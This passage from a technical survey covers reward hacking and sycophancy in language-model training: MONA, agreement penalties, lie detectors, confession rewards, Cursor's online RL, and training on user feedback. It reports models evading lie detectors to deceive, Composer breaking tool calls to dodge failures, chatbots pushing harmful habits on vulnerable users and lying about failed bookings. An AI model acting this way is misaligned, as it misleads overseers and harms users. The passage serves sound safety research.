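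MONA doesn't limit the agent to the overseer's ability. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the result that the expert would achieve from the next situation onwards. At each step, the agent picks the action that would leave the expert in the best position, which may not be the action the expert would have picked. With perfect foresight, the agent would be optimal. These guarantees concern the measured reward, so they are only as useful as that measure.

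### How much the overseer can foresee

Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox to simulate a less reliable overseer. They also varied the horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count in training. Pure MONA counts none. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but a longer horizon also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with heavy noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without tampering. Finding that horizon is harder outside a simulation, because the researchers could see when the agent had blocked the camera, and a developer may not be able to.

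Approval has to rest on whether a step seems sensible in advance. If the overseer is shown what actually happens, to improve its foresight, an action can influence its own approval. In the loan environment, the researchers passed each summary to a fixed copy of the decision model and used the resulting loan decision as the approval. The summarising model soon learnt to put nationality into the tone of its summaries again, because the copy responded to it. Hindsight feedback instead waits for the outcome, which works for a sale whose result the chatbot can't alter but is risky for an agent that can arrange the result.

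Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval. The safest is to ask whether the step would help the overseer finish the task personally, but this rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the step is if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. An overseer could also consult a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. But traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the trick without knowing it was there.

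There has been little follow-up work on this question. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with approval that a program had learnt from examples. The best run showed no tampering, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that has learnt almost nothing has few chances to tamper, so this result is weak evidence of safety. The learnt approval also subtracted points for behaviour that resembled known tampering, so it relied on someone having labelled that tampering beforehand, whereas MONA was meant to work without that knowledge.

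### Choosing the size of a step

MONA removes an agent's incentive to set up later rewards, but the agent still has reason to impress the overseer now. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix sycophancy, because an agent can flatter in a single step. Their programming model could also cheat within one step, by writing code that returned the expected output for each test. MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't tamper for other reasons, such as a habit from earlier training.

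They advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. If the shop treats "resolve this complaint" as one step, the assistant can send the voucher, close the complaint and clear the log before anyone judges it. If every email and database entry is a separate step, the reviewer faces hundreds of small approvals and may approve a harmful one, like the testers who approved dangerous commands.

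The shop can avoid some of this by separating approval from the training reward. Only irreversible actions need approval before they happen. For training, a rested reviewer can score a sample of the other steps days later, seeing what the assistant knew at each point but not how the case ended.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because they considered those systems too weak and the stakes too low to justify the loss of performance. They recommended better monitoring first. Agents have since gained access to more valuable systems. Anthropic reports that its automated check stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about two thousand units of running software and from deleting others that were training AI models. These actions were dangerous rather than attempts to win approval, but an agent with that much access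 could also reach the logs and scores its developers use to judge it.

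## Correcting the reward for agreement and dishonesty

Neither decoupled approval nor MONA lowers the score of a single reply that flatters a customer. If reviewers prefer such replies, the developer can correct the reward itself by subtracting points for agreeing with a false belief or deceiving the user. The hard part is recognising the behaviour reliably enough to penalise it.

### The smallest penalty that stops the rise

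Shapira and colleagues look for the correction that changes the trained model least. They consider every policy that agrees with a user's false belief no more often than the base model does, and pick the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that there is exactly one, and that a developer can get it by training as usual on a corrected reward:

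$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, A(x,y)$$

Here *A* is 1 if the user's belief is false and the answer agrees with it, and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are again the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers in the base model. If corrections have the larger average weight, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

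In the warranty example, where 62% of reviewers prefer the agreeing answer, agreeing answers score 0.49 and corrections score 0. The average weights are $e^{0.49\beta}$ and 1, so λ is 0.49 at any β. Subtracting λ from the agreeing answers' score brings it to 0, the same as corrections, so the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as the base model did. Without the subtraction, it would agree 53% of the time at a β of 2.

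Because the penalty lowers the reward for all agreeing answers to a prompt by the same amount, it keeps the reward's learned preferences within each kind of answer, including those for clarity, tone and persuasive falsehoods. In the earlier case of one brilliantly written falsehood among 100 agreeing answers, the formula gives no penalty at a β of 0.5. At a β of 2, it gives a penalty of 1.70, which holds agreement at 30%. The base model gave that falsehood 0.3% of the time, but it now makes up nearly all the agreeing answers, a change that a developer would miss by measuring only the agreement rate.

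The base model may already agree too often. The three open models that Yang and colleagues studied had acquired most of their sycophancy before preference training began, and this penalty would not remove it. A larger penalty can push agreement lower. In the warranty example, a λ of 1 at a β of 2 would reduce it to about 13%, but would also move the policy further from the one that the reviewers' preferences would otherwise produce.

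Calculating a separate λ for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the values may not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a version with one λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps average agreement at the base model's level, though agreement can rise on some prompts and fall on others.

The developer still has to know which beliefs are false. At a β of 5, a penalty of 0.49 divides the odds of agreement by 11.6 wherever it applies. If the software mistakenly applied it to customers who were right, a model that would have agreed with them 90% of the time would agree only 44% of the time.

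Shapira and colleagues prove these results but don't test the penalty in training. They consider it fairly easy to reduce agreement once a reliable detector exists. There is still no measurement of whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

### An agreement signal inside the reward model

In an earlier paper, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on about 400 labelled examples to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

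In the test, users asked for comments on a poem and said that they liked or disliked it. A sycophantic model praises the poem more when the user likes it. Papadatos and Freedman used best-of-N sampling, generating up to 32 comments per request and keeping the one with the highest reward. With the original reward from UltraRM, a public reward model, the difference in praise grew with the number of comments generated, but with the penalised reward it shrank. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced the difference even without the penalty, so not every reward model encourages sycophancy.

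The first version of the probe learned only from questions of opinion, so it gave a positive sycophancy score to any agreement, including agreement with plain facts. To fix this, Papadatos and Freedman added questions on which the user could be right or wrong, and labelled an answer sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant were wrong. They used the penalised reward to choose among 32 comments but never to train a policy, which would give a model far more opportunity to find the probe's mistakes.

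### Examples in which the user may be wrong

Developers can also teach disagreement directly, with invented examples. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues turned 17 public language datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. They then added an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with each claim, whether or not it was true. From these examples, the model learned to judge the claim regardless of the professor's opinion.

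After a short round of fine-tuning, Google's Flan-PaLM models repeated users' opinions 4.7 to 10 percentage points less often on questions that have no correct answer. The larger models also stopped agreeing with users about obviously false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, although the fine-tuning examples contained no arithmetic. The smallest model, with eight billion parameters, instead accepted every false sum.

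Wei and colleagues attribute this failure to gaps in the small model's knowledge. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the right answers in the examples seem unrelated to anything in the prompt, and the model may learn to agree or disagree at random. They therefore removed the claims that each model got wrong when no user expressed an opinion. Without this step, a model with 62 billion parameters also behaved erratically. The shop should likewise build its examples from warranty terms that its chatbot gets right when a customer asks neutrally.

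Later work changed where the target answers come from. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) takes the model's current answer to a plain question and trains the model to give the same answer when a user suggests a wrong one. This avoids using answers from an older model, which can carry over its weaker abilities and outdated standards. However, it also trains the model to repeat any mistakes in its own answers.

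The mix of correct and mistaken users in the training data matters as much as the preferred replies. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) builds two preference pairs from each trivia question. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrects it. In the other, the user is right and the preferred reply agrees. A model trained on only the first kind of pair could satisfy the training objective by always disagreeing.

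### The cost in openness to correction

Suppressing sycophancy can also make a model reject corrections it needs. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems in four small open models. When a model answered correctly, the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it answered wrongly, they gave it a reference note with evidence for the right answer. Before any attempt to reduce its sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 71% of its correct answers when challenged and corrected 61% of its wrong ones after receiving the note, on average across four datasets.

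They then used DPO in two settings. The first taught only resistance, using preference pairs that favoured replies that kept a correct answer. The second added pairs that favoured accepting evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. A good result is negative for giving way and positive for accepting evidence.

| Dataset | Resistance only: gives way | Resistance only: accepts evidence | Both: gives way | Both: accepts evidence |
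|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training for resistance alone reduced sycophancy on all four datasets, but on fact-checking it also made the model much less likely to accept a reference note that proved it wrong. Measuring only sycophancy would miss this problem. Adding the other pairs fixed it, but the model then gave way more often than before on mathematics. Across the four models and four datasets, the combined training failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 cases.

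Training a model to resist giving way can backfire if it rarely gives way to begin with. Qwen3-8B gave way on only 17% of its correct answers before this training, which raised the rate on every dataset. Ma and colleagues also found that the internal components behind giving way overlap substantially with those behind accepting evidence, which may explain why it is hard to change one behavior without changing the other.

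All four models already gave less weight to users' claims than to documents. They corrected 7 to 15 percentage points fewer of their errors when the same note appeared as the user's own claim rather than in a document. This puts a customer who quotes the warranty accurately at a disadvantage, which a correction aimed at sycophancy could increase.

Other recent methods reward the two behaviours separately or reward the reasoning behind an answer. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the reward into five components to separate giving way to pressure from ignoring evidence. On a test in which the user suggests an answer, sycophancy fell by 15 to 17 points, although training had not included that form of pressure. On another benchmark, scores for excessive validation and evasive replies improved by 11 to 18 points. Models didn't get better at challenging the framing of a question or a user's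 moral position. This matters for the shop because a customer whose warranty excludes water damage may ask, "My warranty covers water damage, so how do I claim?", and a chatbot that withstands "Are you sure?" may still explain how to claim.

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) reward each reasoning step for reducing uncertainty about the answer. If a step moves the model from an even split between two answers to 90% confidence in one, uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, and the step earns the difference. Uncertainty would fall just as much if the model became 90% sure of the wrong answer, so the reward also depends on whether the final answer is correct. Beigi and colleagues report truthfulness gains of 31.9 to 46.4% across three models of about seven billion parameters. The method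 needs an answer key, so it suits factual questions better than advice about a quarrel.

### When a detector becomes part of the reward

Penalising agreement or deception across thousands of new answers requires an automatic detector, and training reinforces the agreeing or deceptive answers it misses. Suppose the shop's detector catches 90% of the base model's agreeing answers but always misses the other 10%, which imply that the warranty covers water damage without stating it. If the penalty is 0.49 and β is 5, the flagged answers lose their advantage, while the missed ones keep their full reward.

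| Kind of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees, and the detector flags it | 27% | 21% |
| Agrees, and the detector misses it | 3% | 26% |
| Corrects the customer | 70% | 53% |

Total agreement rises from 30% to 47%, but the detector's count falls from 27% to 21%, so a manager who relied on the detector would report an improvement. Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because even an unlimited penalty would leave agreement at 33%, all of it in answers the detector misses.

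Real training finds such gaps under some conditions but not others. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a lie detector that helps reviewers label training data. They built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, an app's internal log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive reply is that nothing unusual has happened and that usage is up by 12%.

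The detector was a probe on the activations of a small Llama model, trained on 5% of the examples. A fixed rule simulated the reviewers, giving an undetected lie a score of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Reviewers would therefore choose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. If the detector catches 70% of lies, a random lie scores an average of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, so a model gains by lying only if it learns which lies the detector misses.

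The training method affected how often models deceived users because only one of the two methods let them explore. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the model can discover which of its own lies earn a high reward. With a weak detector, GRPO produced models that deceived users in more than 85% of replies. DPO learns from a fixed pair of answers, so the model cannot explore in this way. It kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, though the models were still not reliably honest.

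GRPO also produced mostly honest models when the detector caught a high enough share of lies, or when a strong KL penalty held the model close to an honest reference. A strong penalty keeps the model from often giving evasive answers that the reference would rarely give. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, training methods that explore little and strongly constrain the model to stay close to a trusted honest one, and separate monitoring for signs that the model has adapted to the detector.

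These thresholds may not hold in other settings. The experiments used one dataset, simulated reviewers and models of at most eight billion parameters that had already learned to be fairly honest. They counted a statement as a lie only if it directly contradicted information in the prompt, so the results provide little evidence about flattery or selective omission. Detectors improve as models grow, but Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

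### Rewarding an honest report

If penalising bad answers teaches a model to hide them, a developer can reward it for disclosing them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a trial of this idea with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, a second output about how well the answer followed the instructions. In the confession, the model must list the explicit and implicit requirements, assess whether the answer met each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

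A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score affects only the training of the confession, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another for reporting the cheating.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that the letter had failed the requirement, although the labels might have satisfied a careless grader.

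OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how common violations were. It would be about 9% if the model broke an instruction in half of all cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

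A further experiment used the same weak grader for the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which scored higher for accuracy with the weak grader but lower with a stronger one. Its confessions still became more honest during training, and it eventually reported almost every failure to comply. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth with evidence is easier than inventing a consistent story that passes the grader. The method relies heavily on this assumption because training doesn't require labels that establish whether the answer really broke an instruction. A more capable model might invent such a story just as easily.

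Confessions don't prevent bad answers, and OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept. When the model missed a violation, it was usually because an ambiguous instruction confused it or it didn't recognise its mistake. Sycophancy could easily produce similar misses, since a chatbot that treats endorsing a customer's view as good service may report that it met every requirement. The shop could ask a narrower question, such as whether the answer accepted a claim that the warranty terms contradict.

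The shop also has to maintain this separation in later decisions. If it deducts points from answers whose confessions admit a fault, or removes those answers from the training data, training will start to discourage honest confessions. It is safer to use the confessions to find problems for people to investigate.

### Checks before adding a correction

The shop should measure the detector's error rate on answers that someone has checked against the facts. Suppose the warranty specialist collects 200 answers that agree with a false belief, and the detector catches 180. The measured catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 94%, so the shop can't tell whether the detector meets Cundy and Gleave's recommendation. The shop also has to repeat the measurement after training, because the catch rate can fall. In the example above, the detector caught 90% of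 agreeing answers from the base model but only 44% of those from the trained model.

False alarms need equal attention, because most users may be right. Suppose 1,000 customers state a belief about the warranty and 900 are right. The chatbot agrees with 855 of the customers who are right and 30 of the 100 who are wrong. A detector that flags 90% of the wrongful agreement and 5% of the rightful agreement would flag 27 wrong answers and about 43 correct ones, so more than 60% of its penalties would fall on correct answers.

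If the detector is a language model, its instructions can add their own bias, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with their graders. They searched for values that favour sycophantic answers, and 86% of the top 50 were linked to emotional validation. An instruction to reward warmth could therefore undo part of a penalty on agreement.

The shop also needs a second detector that never affects the reward or the choice of training data. It should work differently from the training detector, since two probes trained on the same examples may miss the same answers. If the reward uses a probe on the model's activations, the second detector could be a grader that compares each answer with the warranty terms. If the training detector flags fewer answers for agreement over time but the second doesn't, the model may have learned to evade the training detector. The specialist should then read a random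 sample of answers that neither detector flagged, because both may have missed the same problem.

Finally, the test prompts should include customers who are right. The shop can write each question in two versions, one in which the customer believes the warranty covers water damage and one in which the customer correctly believes it doesn't. It should report the results for each version separately, because an average could hide the fact that the chatbot contradicts everyone. In a few prompts, the customer should correct a mistake the chatbot has made by quoting the relevant clause, to test whether the chatbot can still admit it was wrong.

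## Training on the feedback of live users

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its Tab model on whether programmers accept the model's suggestions. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the prediction by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, far more than paid reviewers could judge.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with three numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

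$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion when acceptance is at least 25% likely and staying silent otherwise. The developer sets this threshold by choosing the scores. If a rejection scored −0.75 instead of −0.25, the threshold would be 50%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of a suggestion.

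The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers would accept about as many suggestions as before, given the same number of requests. The model seems mainly to have learned to hold back suggestions that they would have rejected. That makes the editor less distracting, but Cursor doesn't report whether the accepted code got better.

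A programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it ten minutes later. Suppose programmers accept 30% of a certain kind of suggestion. Each suggestion earns an average of 0.30 − 0.25 = +0.05, so training encourages the model to make more of them. But if programmers later delete half of the accepted code and the developer counts those cases as rejections, only 15% count as accepted. The average falls to 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, which trains the model to withhold them. Counting later deletions is a simple form of hindsight feedback.

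The developer also has to decide what counts as a rejection. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), a team that rebuilt Cursor's loop with open software counted a suggestion as rejected unless the programmer's next action was to press Tab within 10 seconds. Someone who spends 11 seconds checking a long suggestion would count as rejecting it, so this rule could favour short, obvious code. The team had too few live users to test this and used scores from a language model instead, so its results are weak evidence about real programmers.

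Edits carry more information than a yes or no, but the size of an edit may not show how wrong the draft was. Suppose an employee at the shop corrects the chatbot's draft from "the warranty covers water damage" to "the warranty doesn't cover water damage". The edit is small but reverses the answer. A reward based on the share of words kept would score this false draft higher than a correct draft that the employee rewrote in a friendlier tone. The edits are useful for training only after someone has sorted them by what they changed.

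### An agent that learned to avoid failure

In 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company releases a version of the model, collects users' responses, converts them into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the updated model for regressions before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so the feedback has little time to become outdated.

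In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error and doesn't say how long an edit had to stay in the code to count as kept.

Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent gives to read a file or run a command. Cursor's software discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

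Simple arithmetic shows why the model gained from this. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. An attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. In the basic policy gradient method, a discarded example changes nothing, just as if it had earned 0. Breaking the call is therefore better than trying whenever the agent is more likely to fail than succeed. Once a broken call also earns −1, trying is better.

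The second exploit involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, and the agent learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking is appropriate when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward it never scored worse than editing. Cursor reports that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. The company noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, though it doesn't explain what it changed.

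Both exploits show that missing data and inaction need their own scores, based on how much they hinder the user. Tab should get a 0 when it shows no suggestion, because the programmer just keeps typing. But a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug and gets an unnecessary question has lost time.

The shop's list of outcomes to score would include customers who leave before the survey, conversations the chatbot passes to an employee, and repeated requests for an order number. If the shop ignores unrated conversations, the chatbot can raise its average rating by driving angry customers away before the survey appears. The shop could score these departures by questioning a random sample of the customers who left.

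### Do live users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product increases the risk of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. But they argue that the hacking is also less likely to go unnoticed. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and won't tolerate cheating, so each exploit effectively serves as a bug report.

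The argument holds only if users notice the exploit, react against it, and do so in a way that the developer measures separately from the reward. Programmers often meet the first two conditions, since code that doesn't run is easy to notice. They are less likely to notice a hidden bug. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. In the one case where Cursor says how it discovered an exploit, someone had to be watching a chart to see that the rate of edits was falling.

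Users may reward the exploit in ordinary conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Meta trained its assistant on Love reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart and added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights of those two rewards at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight of the heart score. They then compared three versions in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each version.

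| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The models learned to say goodbye and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes repeated its farewell at every turn while the user was still typing.

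Users gave that version more hearts than either of the others, so the exploit was an improvement by its own reward. Hearts are so rare that the 28% rise means about 280 more per million messages, while messages containing "bye" rose by about 20,800 per million. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading replies. They suggest counting the heart score only when a reply is also helpful enough, which is similar to setting a minimum for correctness, but they haven't tested this.

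A second system, at Meta, gives Cursor's argument some support. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward came mainly from trained annotators, and Meta tested new versions on users in seven-day A/B tests. The developers optimized version 12 too aggressively. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. But the A/B test exposed a fault that the reward model had missed, as a measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%.

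But the A/B test could only expose an exploit that made people use the product less. A character that kept people talking by flattering them would have passed, just as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew passed its own A/B test. Nie and colleagues decided against using thumbs-up reactions or continued conversation as a direct reward. They found that users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often give one to the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups scores long answers above clarifying questions. Many thumbs-ups also come at the end of a chat, among thanks and compliments. Reaction rates differ so much between types of chat, such as romantic role-play and image requests, that the predictor can score the type of chat instead of the quality of the reply. They used these signals only to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning, and now aim to keep the reward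 model's preference for a new version below 65%.

Frequent releases make slow changes harder to see. A five-hour cycle allows up to 33 new versions a week. If each were 0.1 percentage points worse than the last on some measure, no comparison between consecutive versions would reveal the decline, but the total loss after a week would be 3.3 points. A team that updates this often should also compare each new version with a fixed one from weeks earlier.

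### Harm aimed at a small group of users

An average can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated what a model might learn if some users reward it for treating them badly. The study used simulated users because repeatedly training a model on real people's reactions to harmful advice would be expensive and ethically questionable.

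The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training that behaved well in nearly all of their tests. In each round, it talked to users played by another language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these conversations with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, before starting the next round.

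| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to do it |
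| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That is plausible for bookings, where nobody can see the failed tool call, but much less so for therapy, where many people would value an honest answer. The researchers therefore changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded good advice and a minority rewarded encouragement. Notes from earlier sessions described the minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

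Even when vulnerable users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them and to behave appropriately with nearly everyone else. One model, trained with 10% vulnerable users, told a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days to take a small dose to get through his working week. A model earns the most reward by treating the two groups differently, so a larger share of sensible users doesn't remove the incentive.

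The model learned to target vulnerable users even when the notes didn't call them "gullible". In a further test with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another test, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Withholding personal notes from the model would therefore not be enough to prevent targeting.

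Paid reviewers are safer in this respect because a model usually has no information about the reviewer who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on reviewers in general. Live users rate replies to their own messages, which reveal a good deal about them.

### Why the safeguards only partly worked

Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into each round of training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard worked. The tests were also poor at detecting the harm. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

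They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a set of written principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every case. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the obvious cases, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that passed.

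In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had access to the failed tool call and was instructed to treat hiding errors from the user as deceptive, but it still missed many of these replies. Training reinforced the replies it missed, just as it reinforced the lies that Cundy and Gleave's lie detector missed.

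Reading random conversations is a weak check too. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations includes two of theirs on average and has a 13% chance of including none. Reading the conversations that earned the highest rewards for each type of request is more efficient, because training reinforces those most.

The simulation limits what these results can establish. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, told the simulated users how to react, and had the booking tool fail every time. In the action-advice setting, users who took the harmful step always had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The researchers say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. They also chose the 2% figure themselves, so it doesn't estimate how many real users are vulnerable.

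Later evidence from real products supports part of the finding. The GPT-4o update encouraged users much as the models in the therapy setting did, though nothing suggests that it targeted a small group. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the extra reactions came mostly from conversations involving role-play, relationship support and companionship, so an overall average would understate the change for people who use the assistant that way. No published study appears to have tested whether training on real users' feedback leads a model to target vulnerable people. Developers have good reason to check for this behavior, though they have no basis yet for predicting how common it is.

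### Saved memory and personalisation

A model's earlier outputs can also affect its later ones independently of the reward. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from their reward model, then trained on conversations with real users. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages. Saved memory carries such influences from one conversation to the next without retraining. If a chatbot agrees that a user's friend was at fault, the user may return more convinced, and the chatbot then reads a saved note about the friend's bad behaviour before it answers.

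Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for their everyday questions, making 90 requests each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, based on Reddit posts whose writers other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, or with a short memory profile based on them. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

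| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with past conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a summary of the user had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the conversations it came from. This may be partly because the prompt containing the summary also asked the model to personalise its answer. For Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even unrelated conversations that involved no particular user raised sycophancy, by 15 and 9 points respectively, so some of the effect comes from the longer prompt. GPT 5.1's results indicate that memory need not make a model more agreeable.

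Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked for the cause in how memory software chooses what to save. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then tested whether models that had answered a question correctly on their own would switch to the answer the belief implied. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the whole earlier conversation. With commercial memory systems, the rate was 41.2% for Mem0, 34.3% for MemOS and 18.1% for Zep. On science questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

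The memory systems tended to store the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the later rate on the moral dilemmas was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction. When the user was right, saved memories led models to correct 72 to 87% of their initial errors on the moral dilemmas, so deleting every stored belief would lose that benefit.

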